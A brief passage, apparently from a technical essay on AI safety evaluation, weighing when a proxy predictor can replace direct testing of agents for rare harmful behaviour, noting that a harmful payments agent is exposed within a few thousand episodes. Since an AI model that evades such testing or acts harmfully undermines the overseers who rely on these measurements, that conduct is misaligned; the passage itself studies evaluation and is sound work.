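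An auditor judging one particular agent is closer to the first case, because no prediction can replace evidence from that agent. A developer looking for any version that meets the limit is closer to the second. Even then, the proxy saves little testing on versions that are far too harmful, because direct tests expose a version like the original payments agent within a few thousand episodes. It saves the most testing on versions just above the limit, which would otherwise take millions of episodes to reject, but it can identify them only if it predicts the rate of harm to within about one episode in a million.
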